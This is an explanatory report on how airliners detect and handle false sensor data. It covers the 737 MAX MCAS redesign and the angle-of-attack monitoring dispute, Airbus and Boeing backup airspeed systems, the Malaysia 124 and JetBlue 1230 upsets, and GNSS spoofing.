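Simulator tests during certification showed that a fault in a flight control computer's processor or memory could by itself move the stabilizer, even without bad data from the angle-of-attack vanes. Safety would then depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. The FAA's Technical Advisory Board, a panel of specialists who had not worked on the original certification, made fixing this problem one of 11 conditions for finding the redesign safe.

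In Boeing's redesign, each computer calculates the trim commands and compares them with the other's output. Once they have disagreed for a total of one second, the computer that detected the mismatch blocks the other's commands and takes over. At the MCAS rate, a faulty command would move the stabilizer about 0.27 degrees in that time.

For this check, the standby computer switches to the same input data as the computer in control. The check therefore catches errors in calculation but not in measurement, since a false angle of attack would lead both computers to the same wrong command. Sharing the data also reduces false alarms. In one of Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different inputs, much as the channels on the A330 at Taipei had. Boeing then aligned the calculations further by giving the standby computer the elevator commands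 from the computer in control, and added another monitor in case those commands were corrupt.

### The accident readings in the new logic

| Readings | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610: left vane about 21 degrees too high | About 21 degrees | MCAS switches off |
| Ethiopian 302: left 74.5 degrees, right never above 15.3 | At least 59 degrees | MCAS switches off |
| Both vanes frozen at 4 degrees | None | MCAS stays on and uses 4 degrees |
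| Both vanes jump to the same high angle | None | MCAS gives one nose-down command |

On both accident flights, the comparison would have detected the disagreement soon after the crew raised the flaps. The other changes would have helped even without the comparison. The middle-value step starts from zero, so it would have followed the right vane, whose reading was lower and correct. The left reading was also probably above the threshold before the flaps were up, so it would not have counted as a new rise.

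The new software would not have stopped the stick shaker or corrected the captain's speed and altitude readings, which also depend on the left vane. The crews would still have faced confusing warnings and readings, but the aircraft would not have kept pushing its nose down.

The comparison cannot detect a fault if both vanes freeze at the same ordinary angle. If the aircraft then slowed towards a stall, MCAS would stay inactive and no warning light would come on. The stick shakers use the same two vanes, so they would probably not activate either, which is a bigger loss. XL Airways 888T lost its stall protection in the same way, through frozen vanes.

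On Lufthansa 1829, an A321, the angle-of-attack protection activated when its threshold dropped to a frozen reading. It held its nose-down demand for as long as the false angle exceeded the threshold. The same fault would do less harm on the redesigned MAX. The MCAS threshold also varies with Mach number, so a change of speed could in principle bring it below the frozen angle during manual flight. MCAS would then give one nose-down command, smaller at high Mach, and could not give another because the reading would never fall.

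The FAA considered two vanes failing together at similar high angles even less likely than two failing one after the other. That is reasonable for bird strikes, but ice tends to produce matching errors because both vanes are measuring nearly the same angle when they freeze. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), an earlier order with the same title that covers the Boeing 727, followed reports of false stick-shaker warnings as Boeing aircraft accelerated at the top of a climb. Investigators found that ice had immobilised the vanes. However, vanes usually freeze at normal angles, which are too low to activate MCAS.

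### Why the FAA accepted flight without MCAS

The new comparison uses only two vanes, so when they disagree it cannot identify the faulty one and can only switch MCAS off. During an approach to a stall with one vane frozen, MCAS first uses the frozen vane's reading because it is the lower one, then shuts down when the other vane reads more than 5.5 degrees higher.

Several commenters, including families of the people killed on Ethiopian 302, asked how an aircraft that needs MCAS to meet the rules could be safe without it. The FAA answered that the rules on control feel apply to an aircraft with everything working. After a failure, the aircraft has to be capable of continued safe flight and landing, as a twin-engine airliner is on one engine. Functions essential for this have to survive any single failure, but other functions may be lost.

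The FAA put MCAS in the second group. MCAS acts only at angles of attack that normal flight never reaches. If a pilot reaches them with MCAS off, pushing the column forward still lowers the nose. The FAA and Boeing flight-tested the stall behaviour with MCAS on and off.

This argument is convincing for MCAS, but weaker if it assumes that a vane failure and an approach to a stall are independent. A bad vane can also cause a false stall warning and wrong speeds on one side of the cockpit, and a distracted crew with unreliable speeds is more likely to fly too slowly. The FAA also tested crews with false high readings at critical moments such as take-off, so it did not rely only on the two events being unlikely to coincide. The US pilots' union ALPA (2020) called the engineering fixes sound.

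### The dispute over a third source

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed order. AirInsight reported that the British pilots' union BALPA was among those asking for a third angle-of-attack sensor. With three readings, the computers could reject one that disagreed with the other two and keep MCAS running. Some commenters proposed a synthetic third value, calculated from other measurements, because a third vane would be exposed to the same birds and weather. The FAA replied that the aircraft did not need the extra redundancy because it could fly safely without MCAS.

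That reply dealt with only part of what a third source could do. If the computers could identify the faulty vane, they could also keep its data out of the airspeed and altitude displays and stop the false stick shaker. The FAA treated requests about the displays as unrelated to repeated MCAS commands, the unsafe condition it was correcting. It agreed that a false stick shaker could distract a crew, but found that the shaker did not affect control of the aircraft. It also declined to add a procedure for pulling the stick shaker's circuit breaker, partly because some pilots could not easily reach it from their seats.

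Other regulators wanted further changes. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) says Canada required a way to silence a false stick shaker because the noise and vibration made it harder to fly safely. EASA asked for a cap on the circuit breaker to make it easier to pull, but AirInsight's *EASA endorses FAA modifications, adding only minor additional restrictions* describes disappointment that EASA did not also require synthetic airspeed before the aircraft returned to service.

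EASA's director, Patrick Ky, thought the aircraft was safe enough with two angle-of-attack vanes but could be safer with a third source of data. He told Fortune (2020) that a software-based synthetic sensor would take 20 to 24 months to develop. It would be required on the 737-10, the largest MAX, and Boeing would then add it to the others. When EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, it said Boeing had committed to further improvements "at our insistence" (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

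EASA later decided that the improvement did not have to be a third sensor. FlightGlobal reports that the agency found "no formal requirement" for one and accepted better monitoring of the two vanes, along with a switch for choosing the air data source. The agency considered this design more robust but acknowledged that it might lose some of the speed-trim function.

### Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system

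The resulting system has five monitors, which test whether each vane behaves as it should at a given stage of flight. Boeing describes three of them. The first checks that a vane swings briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts its nose for take-off. The second checks that the reading returns to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. The third checks for signs of a collision, which can turn a vane to a very high angle and cut off its heating current.

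If a vane fails one of these tests, the software either blocks its data or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the faulty vane as left or right. The MAX 10 also has a switch for turning off the stick shaker if the monitors miss an error.

This is a "synthetic" system under US law, but the monitors Boeing describes are plausibility checks and do not calculate a third angle of attack. Unlike the 5.5-degree comparison, they can identify the faulty vane. The Lion Air vane read 21 degrees too high and should have failed the second test because its reading could not return to near zero. The Ethiopian Airlines vane would have failed it too, whether a bird strike or an electrical fault caused the error.

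The monitors also test each vane separately, so two vanes stuck before take-off would both fail the tests even if their readings agreed. Vanes that froze at a normal angle during the climb would already have passed the two take-off tests and would show no sign of a collision. Comparing their readings with an estimate from the lift equation might reveal the fault, but on the 737 a bad vane can also corrupt the airspeed used in that estimate.

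Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging but limited evidence, particularly if the engineers had used some of the same failures to design the monitors. Boeing does not give the number of failures or a false-alarm rate. If there were 30 failures, catching all of them would still be compatible with missing up to about one in ten in future.

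### The retrofit law and the fleet at the end of 2026

Congress required the system in December 2022 as part of a compromise. Under an earlier law, the 737-10 would have needed a redesigned crew-alerting system to be certified after a set deadline. According to CAPA, an aviation research firm, legislators planned to lift that deadline and instead require changes to the whole MAX fleet at Boeing's expense.

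Under the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), every MAX must have the enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. In 2020 the FAA had declined a request for a way to silence the overspeed warning, saying it was unrelated to MCAS. One year after the 737-10 is certified, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX without the changes, and three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them.

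The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, about four years later than Ky's schedule implied. The deadlines are therefore October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those in service (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing (2026) expected to begin deliveries in the following months. The retrofit law also covers the smallest model, the 737-7, which had received its certificate on 3 August after the FAA (2026) required updates to its flight control software and crew alerts.

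For aircraft already in service, the FAA still has to approve the changes on each model. In a December 2025 notice, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, the FAA told airlines to expect installation instructions for the hardware only after the 737-10 is certified. U.S. airlines may therefore keep flying the existing MAX fleet with the 2020 software and no enhanced monitors until October 2029, almost nine years after the aircraft returned to service.

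## What the aircraft does once air data are rejected

The redesigned 737 MAX can switch off MCAS when its angle-of-attack vanes disagree, but a fly-by-wire airliner always needs elevator control. When air data fail, its flight computers therefore change to simpler control laws that need fewer measurements. The aircraft can also replace the missing value with one calculated from different sensors, as Airbus and Boeing aircraft now do for airspeed.

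### Control laws after a loss of air data

According to the ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022), the A330's flight controls stop using an airspeed source in flight if it differs from the median by more than 16 knots for at least 10 seconds. If the remaining two sources then differ by more than 16 knots for one second, the flight controls stop using both.

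The table below combines the A330 logic described by the ATSB and the BEA with what happened on XL Airways Flight 888T, an A320. The autopilot column applies to aircraft without Airbus's recent upgrades.

| Air data lost | Control law | Protections left | Automatic trim | Autopilot and autothrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three units | Normal | All | On | Available |
| Two units, or the last two disagree | Alternate 2 | Load factor limit; a warning replaces stall protection | On | Lost |
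| All three units, after the crew switch them off | Alternate 2 | Load factor limit; stall warning if the aircraft has a backup speed scale | On | Lost |
| All three units, on an A320 with its landing gear down | Direct | None, though the stall warning can still sound | Off | Lost |

The load factor limit, which stops the pilots from overstressing the structure, remains because accelerometers measure load factor without air data. For the same reason, pulling or pushing the stick in alternate law still commands a load factor, as it does in normal law. Losing the inertial units is therefore worse for the flight controls than losing air data. In SmartCockpit's training slides, *A340 IR Discrepancy*, the aircraft drops to direct law when those units disagree.

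SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists a single air data fault as a trigger for alternate 1, a milder law that keeps the bank angle limit. But the two investigation agencies, whose accounts are more reliable, say an A330 stays in normal law if two air data units are still good.

### The case for and against reversion

Envelope protection can overrule the pilots, so a protection that acts on false data can be more dangerous than no protection. The clearest example is Lufthansa 1829, whose crew regained normal handling only after they forced the aircraft into alternate law. Reverting to alternate law also doesn't require anyone to identify the faulty sensor.

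Rejecting air data removes envelope protection in conditions where pilots are more likely to need it. Pitot icing tends to come with storms and turbulence, and the autopilot usually disconnects at the same moment. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits envelope protections with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90 per cent compared with airliners that lack fly-by-wire. Those older aircraft differ in many other ways, so the protections can't account for the whole reduction, but losing them is still a serious drawback.

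On Air France 447, the A330 lost its stall protection because of bad airspeed readings, although its angle-of-attack vanes were working. The falsely low Mach numbers would have made the protection act late, but even a late and crude limit might have kept the aircraft out of such a deep stall. Removing the protection is much easier to justify when the vanes themselves are suspect, because it would then be relying on the wrong angle.

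Airbus has since developed a compromise that limits pitch instead of angle of attack. In alternate law with the flaps retracted, the computers apply one nose-up limit while the pilot holds the stick back and another when the stick is released, and both vary with altitude. The inertial units measure pitch, so blocked probes and frozen vanes do not affect it. If a pilot keeps pulling back, the limit delays a stall but does not prevent it. On Air France 447, it could have given the crew more time. By February 2026, 20 per cent of the A320 family had this upgrade and no A330 did.

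### Flying by pitch and thrust

Pilots can fly safely without an airspeed reading because, at a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a particular combination of pitch and engine thrust produces a predictable speed.

The A330 procedure starts with settings that pilots must know by heart. If they doubt that the flight is safe, they switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, then set:

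- 15 degrees nose-up and full thrust just after take-off;
- 10 degrees and climb thrust from there to 10,000 feet;
- 5 degrees and climb thrust above 10,000 feet.

These settings are deliberately rough and meant to be used only briefly. Once the aircraft is at a safe height, the crew level off and look up more exact values in tables for climb, cruise, descent and approach. They also try to find out which air data units are wrong. According to Airbus' *Safety First* (2007), a crew who can't tell should switch off two units and keep the third, even though it may be wrong, because the stall warning receives angle-of-attack data through it.

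The tables are sound, but they are hard to use for a crew who have just lost the autopilot. The pilots have to recognise the problem, remember the first settings, and then read numbers from a handbook while flying by hand. The BEA found that none of 13 earlier crews appeared to have used the procedure, which suggests that many future crews will not use it either.

### Calculating speed from angle of attack

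The lift equation that gives an angle of attack from airspeed can also give an airspeed from angle of attack. Solved for speed, it becomes

V = √[2nmg / (ρ₀Sk(α − α₀))]

Here ρ₀ is the density of air at sea level, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Using ρ₀ puts the result roughly on the scale of the pilots' displays, so the calculation does not need the altitude. At high Mach numbers, the calculation needs further corrections because the air compresses.

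Take the 200-tonne airliner from the earlier example, flying level with its flaps up while its vanes read 4.2 degrees:

1. The wing is 7 degrees above its zero-lift angle of −2.8 degrees. At 0.1 per degree, the lift coefficient is 0.7.
2. The weight is 1.96 million newtons. Dividing it by the wing area of 360 square metres and by 0.7 gives a dynamic pressure of about 7,790 pascals.
3. At sea-level density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, that pressure corresponds to 113 metres per second, or 219 knots.

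The patent *Alternative method to determine the air mass state of an aircraft* claims a system that also calculates dynamic pressure from lift, lift coefficient and wing area.

Errors in weight have a fairly small effect on the estimate, because speed depends on the square root of weight. If the computer's weight figure is 5 per cent too high, the estimated speed is about 5 knots too high. Vane errors have a larger effect. A reading 1 degree too low raises the estimate from 219 to 237 knots.

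The effect of a vane error also depends on the phase of flight. For small errors, the speed changes by about V/[2(α − α₀)] per degree. For the same aircraft in cruise, at 257 knots and an angle of attack of 2.3 degrees, that is 25 knots per degree, the figure the BEA gives for an A330. On approach, the BEA's figure is only 5 knots per degree, because the aircraft is slower and the extended flaps make α₀ much more negative.

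### The Backup Speed Scale

Airbus offered the Backup Speed Scale, a simpler display based on angle of attack, as an option on the A330 and A340 from 2006 and on the A320 from 2007. It replaces the speed scale with coloured bands, and the pilots adjust pitch and thrust to keep a pointer in the green band, between too slow and too fast. It also replaces pressure altitude with GPS altitude. Jean-Michel Roy, an Airbus executive, told FlightGlobal that the display followed cases on the A330 and A340 in which the air data system could not isolate the faulty information.

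The scale appears when the crew switch off all three air data units. It gets angle of attack through the inertial half of each ADIRU, so the stall warning keeps working. The crew must not use the speed brakes, which change the relationship between angle of attack and speed, and should keep the wings level while moving the flaps or landing gear.

The procedure allows the scale only below about 25,000 feet, probably because a small vane error in cruise corresponds to a large speed error. Air France 447 was well above that height when its airspeed readings failed, so its crew could not have used the scale at the start. Crews also have no approved way to switch the units back on in flight, so switching them off is a poor response to ice that soon melts.

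The crew of a Malaysia Airlines A330 used the scale in better conditions on 18 July 2018. An engineer at Brisbane had covered the aircraft's three pitot probes to keep out mud wasps, and nobody removed the covers before take-off. The aircraft took off with 229 people on board and no usable airspeed readings. The crew tried to diagnose the fault without first completing the memorised settings, but they kept the aircraft under control and levelled off at about 11,000 feet.

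About 12 minutes after starting the take-off, the crew switched off the air data units. They then flew with the backup speed scale for 50 minutes, checking it against ground speeds from air traffic control. The aircraft landed at a ground speed of 152 knots, 24.5 tonnes above its normal maximum landing weight, and stopped 1,600 metres before the end of the runway. Nobody was hurt. The ATSB estimates that the aircraft exceeded its maximum flap speed by up to 14 knots during the climb, before the scale was on, and by up to 5 knots during the descent, when the crew were using it.

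The investigators called the scale "highly effective in reducing flight crew workload". Conditions were favourable, with clear weather and light winds, and both pilots had used the scale in a simulator earlier that year. Switching off the air data units meant the crew had to control cabin pressure by hand and lower the landing gear by gravity, which left the gear doors open, and they scraped the runway. The crew also lost nose-wheel steering, so the aircraft needed a tow.

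### A backup speed that the autopilot can use

The newer digital backup speed shows a number instead of coloured bands. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that the computers calculate it from angle of attack, weight and load factor, to within 15 knots. The display strikes through the last digit to remind pilots that the figure is approximate. Backup speed works at all altitudes, and each pilot can turn it on or off with a button, so the crew can switch back to the normal airspeed display when the ice has melted.

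The computers also use the estimate to check the ordinary airspeeds. With this independent check, the autopilot, flight director and autothrust no longer need two air data units that agree:

- With one air data unit left, all three stay available, but the aircraft can't land automatically.
- With only the digital backup speed, they also stay available, but the pilots have to select targets such as heading and altitude themselves.
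- With no air data or backup speed, and the flaps retracted, the autopilot holds level flight and heading while the autothrust aims for the middle of the safe speed range.

The last mode would have suited the first minute of Air France 447 well, since the ordinary airspeeds soon returned.

Airbus also describes automatic switching on the A350, where the computers monitor the air data units and select which speed to display. It plans the same function for the A380. On the upgraded A320 and A330, the crew follows a checklist to select the source. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that automatically removes a false source from the displays and switches to a backup if all the pitot probes are wrong. Automatic switching saves time, but if the computers select a false speed that looks plausible, the crew may have less reason to question it.

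According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023), digital backup speed has been available on all its aircraft since 2021. By February 2026, only 31 per cent of the A320 family and 11 per cent of A330s had it, and the A380 version was still in development. The software is free for eligible aircraft and takes less than five hours to install, but older aircraft may lack the computers it needs. The coloured scale cost about €300,000 per aircraft in 2010.

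Airbus reports that the function already activates more than once a day across the fleet, but it does not give the number of real airspeed failures or measure how well crews handled them. It also reports that its autopilot upgrades have cut disconnections caused by system failures by 70 per cent. That figure includes failures of the landing gear sensors and the flight management system, and flight management system failures had caused most of the losses of automatic flight. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the backup speed kept an autopilot on.

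### Synthetic airspeed on the Boeing 787

The 787 calculates a speed from angle of attack and inertial data and compares it with the speed voted from its three pitot systems. A large difference triggers an "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" message and disconnects the autopilot. The Points Guy's *Why pilots need airspeed indications* adds that the aircraft can show the pilots the calculated speed if all three pitot sources fail.

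On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar 787 flew into ice crystals at 40,000 feet north of Darwin. The ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) found that the voted speed was wrong for about 17 seconds, while the synthetic speed showed that the apparent drop in speed was false. The pilots still saw erratic speeds on both main displays. Within five seconds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to secondary mode, which resembles Airbus's alternate law and has no envelope protection.

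The aircraft entered secondary mode because the voted speed had twice fallen too low for the system to compute a value, each time for more than a tenth of a second. This trigger was separate from the comparison with the synthetic speed. The aircraft remained in that mode for the rest of the flight. The crew had four hours left to Singapore and no autopilot, so they diverted to Darwin and landed safely.

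Two other 787s had changed to secondary mode in bad weather in the previous two years. On one, in March 2014, the voted speed was below 30 knots for only a quarter of a second. That crew got normal mode back four minutes later by switching the flight computers off and on.

Boeing responded by increasing how long the speed must be missing before the controls revert. This should prevent some unnecessary reversions, but it also means the aircraft uses false data slightly longer. The synthetic speed would be better used to keep normal mode running, at least until the pitot readings recovered.

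False airspeed also affected the 787's control feel. The control column gets lighter as measured speed falls, so a sudden false drop could leave it too light at high speed. The FAA warned pilots that moving the column abruptly then could overload the structure. Boeing later limited how quickly the column could lighten, which gives the measured airspeed time to recover before the feel changes much.

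### When the vanes freeze

A speed calculated from angle of attack is only as accurate as the vanes that measure the angle. Suppose the vanes on the 200-tonne airliner freeze at 4.2 degrees. In level flight, the backup speed then stays at 219 knots, even if the aircraft slows to 170 knots and the true angle of attack rises to about 8.8 degrees. If the pilot pulls up and the load factor rises to 1.2, the displayed speed climbs to 240 knots, just as the aircraft needs more speed to avoid a stall. The coloured scale would be equally misleading because its pointer would stay in the green band.

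This would have made a backup speed useless on Lufthansa 1829, where two vanes had frozen but the ordinary airspeeds were correct. On an upgraded aircraft, a false estimate could also make the last working air data unit appear faulty, because the autopilot compares the two.

Pitot probes and angle-of-attack vanes freeze in different ways, so angle of attack is a better backup than a fourth pitot probe would be. But ice can block both, so a safety analysis should not treat their failures as independent. EASA's *AD 2015-0124R3* requires improved detection of blocked vanes on the A330, which also makes the backup speed derived from angle of attack more reliable.

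Airbus's 2025 system also estimates airspeed from the engines, which could reveal a false estimate from frozen vanes. If the probes and vanes both fail and no other airspeed source is available, crews can still use the pitch-and-thrust tables, which don't depend on probes or vanes.

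## Airline service records: how often inputs go wrong

Investigators usually study a flight because something went badly wrong, so their reports show how false inputs cause accidents but are a poor guide to how often inputs fail on ordinary flights. Service records cover more ordinary flights, but calculating a failure rate requires both the number of faults and the number of flight hours, and most published figures omit one of them.

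The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) cites one of the broadest counts, from a 1999 Boeing magazine article. The table lists it alongside counts from earlier sections.

| Fault | Count | Period or fleet | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flight-deck information of any kind | More than 300 accidents and incidents | October 1988 to 1999 | Flight hours, and a breakdown by sensor |
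| At least two pitot probes possibly blocked by water or ice | 16 | Ten Airbus operators, February 2005 to March 2009 | Flight hours, and other operators |
| ADIRU data spikes like those on Qantas 72 | 3 | 128 million hours of operation | Spikes that nobody noticed |
| Activations of Airbus's digital backup speed | More than one a day | Aircraft with the function | How many followed a real fault |
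| Angle-of-attack vane failures | Not published | Several million Boeing 737 flights | The number of failures |

Only the ADIRU count gives a usable rate, about one failure per 43 million hours. With three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 15 million hours to one per 200 million. Boeing's count averages about 27 events a year, but without flight hours nobody can tell whether flying was becoming safer or more dangerous.

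The counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed. The Transavia 737's sticking vane went unnoticed for almost three years. Boeing's search of flight recordings can find such faults without a pilot's report, so it is especially unfortunate that the number of vane failures is missing.

### Malaysia Airlines 124: a failed sensor returns to use

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its ADIRU began using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The unit contained six accelerometers, and Boeing had designed it to keep working with failed parts inside, so that airlines could postpone repairs. The ATSB traced the failure through these steps:

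1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began giving high readings, which is unusual because most accelerometers fail to zero. The ADIRU excluded it and logged a maintenance message.
2. The ADIRU restarted whenever someone switched the aircraft's electrical power off and on. Its software did not check the stored record of failed parts, so it no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty.
3. About a second before the upset, accelerometer 6 also failed. The software excluded it and let accelerometer 5 back into the calculations for the flight controls.

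The captain's display showed the aircraft approaching its stall speed and its maximum speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, then had to pull the thrust levers back because the autothrottle was adding power. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

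Boeing gave crews of its other aircraft types a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but gave 777 crews none because it expected the ADIRU's redundancy to prevent the problem. The 777's flight computers compared the ADIRU's acceleration readings with those from a secondary unit and chose a middle value, which made the first pitch-up less severe. Boeing had kept this step even though analysis during development had ruled out the errors it guarded against.

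The 777's software could reinstate parts after a passing fault, but it did not preserve the record of which faults were permanent, so it used a broken accelerometer again after a restart. Keeping the accelerometer excluded across restarts would have prevented this. Certification tests had not covered a failure that produced high readings, followed by a restart and a second failure. The FAA ordered airlines to return to an older software version in which other functions suppressed the error.

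The manufacturer's records contained four other ADIRUs in which two accelerometers had failed, and none was reported to have produced false output. The ATSB concluded that the accelerometers in those units had not failed to similarly high values, so these cases did not test the flaw.

Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, argue that fault tolerance can hide failures from crews and maintenance staff. By the time of the upset, a processor and a gyroscope in the same ADIRU had also failed, and neither failure had produced a new type of message. Airlines did not have to replace a unit in this condition, and Boeing told investigators that airlines decided whether to do so "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

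### JetBlue 1230: corruption inside a flight control computer

JetBlue 1230, an A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air on 30 October 2025 when its nose dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement within about five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries. The suspected fault was inside one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that the airline used flight recorder data to trace the fault to ELAC 2 and replaced that computer.

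On 28 November, the day Airbus (2025) issued its warning about "intense solar radiation", EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC running software version L104 before the aircraft's next flight. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320-family fleet. Most needed only a return to the previous version, L103+, but Kammel and Philip reported that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware. In the United States, the FAA estimated that about 550 of 2,007 A320-family aircraft might need the change and that each would take three hours' work.

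Fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded by 1 December, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. Going back to the L103+ software also meant giving up a version that FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes as a protection against loss of control.

The suspected mechanism is a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle hits a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. For example, the number 2 is 000010 in binary, and flipping the first digit makes it 100010, or 34. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners rely mainly on redundant channels, because a particle is likely to corrupt only one of them.

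Software can add a second layer of protection. The landing gear system of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that had too little protection of this kind and that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess.

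### The dispute over solar radiation

Ryden and Dyer (2025), radiation experts at the University of Surrey, soon questioned Airbus's explanation. *Expert comment* calls it "somewhat puzzling" because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Dyer told Space.com that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system could have hit the computer, and SIDC considers this more likely than a solar particle. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so if this is right, aircraft with L104 were exposed on every flight and avoiding solar storms would not have protected them.

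The evidence for a bit flip, whatever its origin, is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and ruled out everything except a bit flip, but this method can exclude only the causes the engineers thought of.

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus offer another explanation. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring glitch when control passed from one ELAC to the other, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The French notice said the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover, but the switchover could have either caused the fault or resulted from it.

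Radiation at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times its normal level during a strong solar storm on 11 November, before the recall. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* reports no known ELAC pitch-downs during the storm, but this is weak evidence against radiation as a cause. If L104 caused one upset per million flight hours at normal radiation levels, 2,500 affected aircraft flying for three hours at ten times that level would be expected to have only 0.075 upsets.

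The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its investigation is still listed as ongoing. Its preliminary report of 29 January 2026, which NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, gives ELAC software design as "a possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, kept the ban on L104 in affected aircraft but allowed approved later versions. Neither the report nor the directive mentions radiation.

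### Satellite-navigation spoofing

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates position and time from faint radio signals, such as those from GPS satellites. Jamming covers the signals with noise, so the receiver usually loses its position and can report the loss. Spoofing replaces them with stronger imitations, so the receiver reports a false position as valid. All the receivers on an aircraft pick up the same imitations, so comparing them cannot reveal this common-cause failure.

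Reports of spoofing grew by 193 per cent and reports of jamming by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to figures from the airline association IATA in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). The broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 incidents of spoofing and jamming in 2024, and more than 700 flights with suspected spoofing in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. India counted 1,951 cases of interference between November 2023 and November 2025, but GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* notes that collection began only after the regulator made reporting mandatory.

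Aviation Week's *Spoofing* dates EASA's figure of 6,000 spoofing events to 2024, but RNT Foundation's summary of the article, *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), dates it to 2025. The summary adds that a quarter of the events happened during approach.

IATA reported 54 accidents in 2024, a rate of 1.42 per million flights, which implies roughly 38 million flights. If each of the 430,000 interference incidents affected one flight, about one flight in 90 was affected. But long-haul airlines told Aviation Week that almost every flight from Europe to the Middle East and Asia-Pacific encounters interference. A safety analysis that used the worldwide average would badly underestimate the risk on those routes.

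Unusually, under-reporting of spoofing can also be measured, because equipment can detect interference whether or not a pilot reports it. Slides from a workshop of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), compare pilot reports with detections from December 2025 to May 2026. Pilots reported between about 3 and 8 per cent of detected events. From December to March, monthly pilot reports more than doubled, from 41 to 94, while detections fell from 1,568 to 1,174, so pilot reports alone would have given the wrong trend.

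### Clocks, terrain warnings and inertial positions

A spoofed signal can carry a false date, time and altitude as well as a false position. A spoofing workgroup quoted in Aviation Week found that the effects cascade because so many aircraft systems use GPS. A clock set by GPS can jump, which disrupts any system that depends on the right time.

Terrain warning systems look ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can make them fail. They can order the crew to pull up over flat ground if the false position is among mountains, or suppress a needed warning if it is over the sea. Repeated false alarms may also teach pilots to distrust real ones.

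Spoofed GPS signals can corrupt an aircraft's inertial position, even though inertial units need no radio signals. An uncorrected inertial position typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so many aircraft use GPS to correct it. If a false GPS position starts close to the true one and moves away slowly, those corrections can pull the inertial position along with it. Comparing the two positions then does not reveal the error, which can remain after the spoofing stops. The ICAO slides examine 397 transatlantic flights for lasting effects after spoofing over the Black Sea.

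An aircraft can catch a sudden jump more easily than a slow error. A position that moves 50 nautical miles in one second implies a speed of 180,000 knots, and a time that jumps by an hour conflicts with any ordinary quartz clock. To catch a slow error, the aircraft needs an inertial position that GPS has not corrected, or a source such as ground radio beacons or radar. RTÉ also lists receivers that use several satellite systems, which help if the spoofer imitates only GPS but not if it imitates them all.

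EASA recommends standard phrases for pilots and controllers, better use of electronic flight bags (the crew's tablet computers), more training and enough air traffic control capacity. These help people cope with a false position but do not stop the receivers from accepting it. Airbus's Backup Speed Scale, a defence against bad air data, replaces pressure altitude with GPS altitude, so spoofing can weaken it too.

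### Caught faults that leave no report

Incident reports cannot show how well a check on an aircraft's sensors works without a count of the faults it caught. If three false readings got past the check and each caused an incident, the reports would be the same whether there had been three faults in total or 3,000. The check would have stopped none of the faults in the first case and 99.9 per cent of them in the second.

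Some aircraft software records each data corruption it finds, as the A380's landing gear software did. Daniels does not know how often it found one in service, but suspects that bit flips are common and that most designs cope with them. If so, aircraft may have handled thousands of bit flips without anyone reporting them, while one suspected failure led to a recall of 6,000 aircraft.

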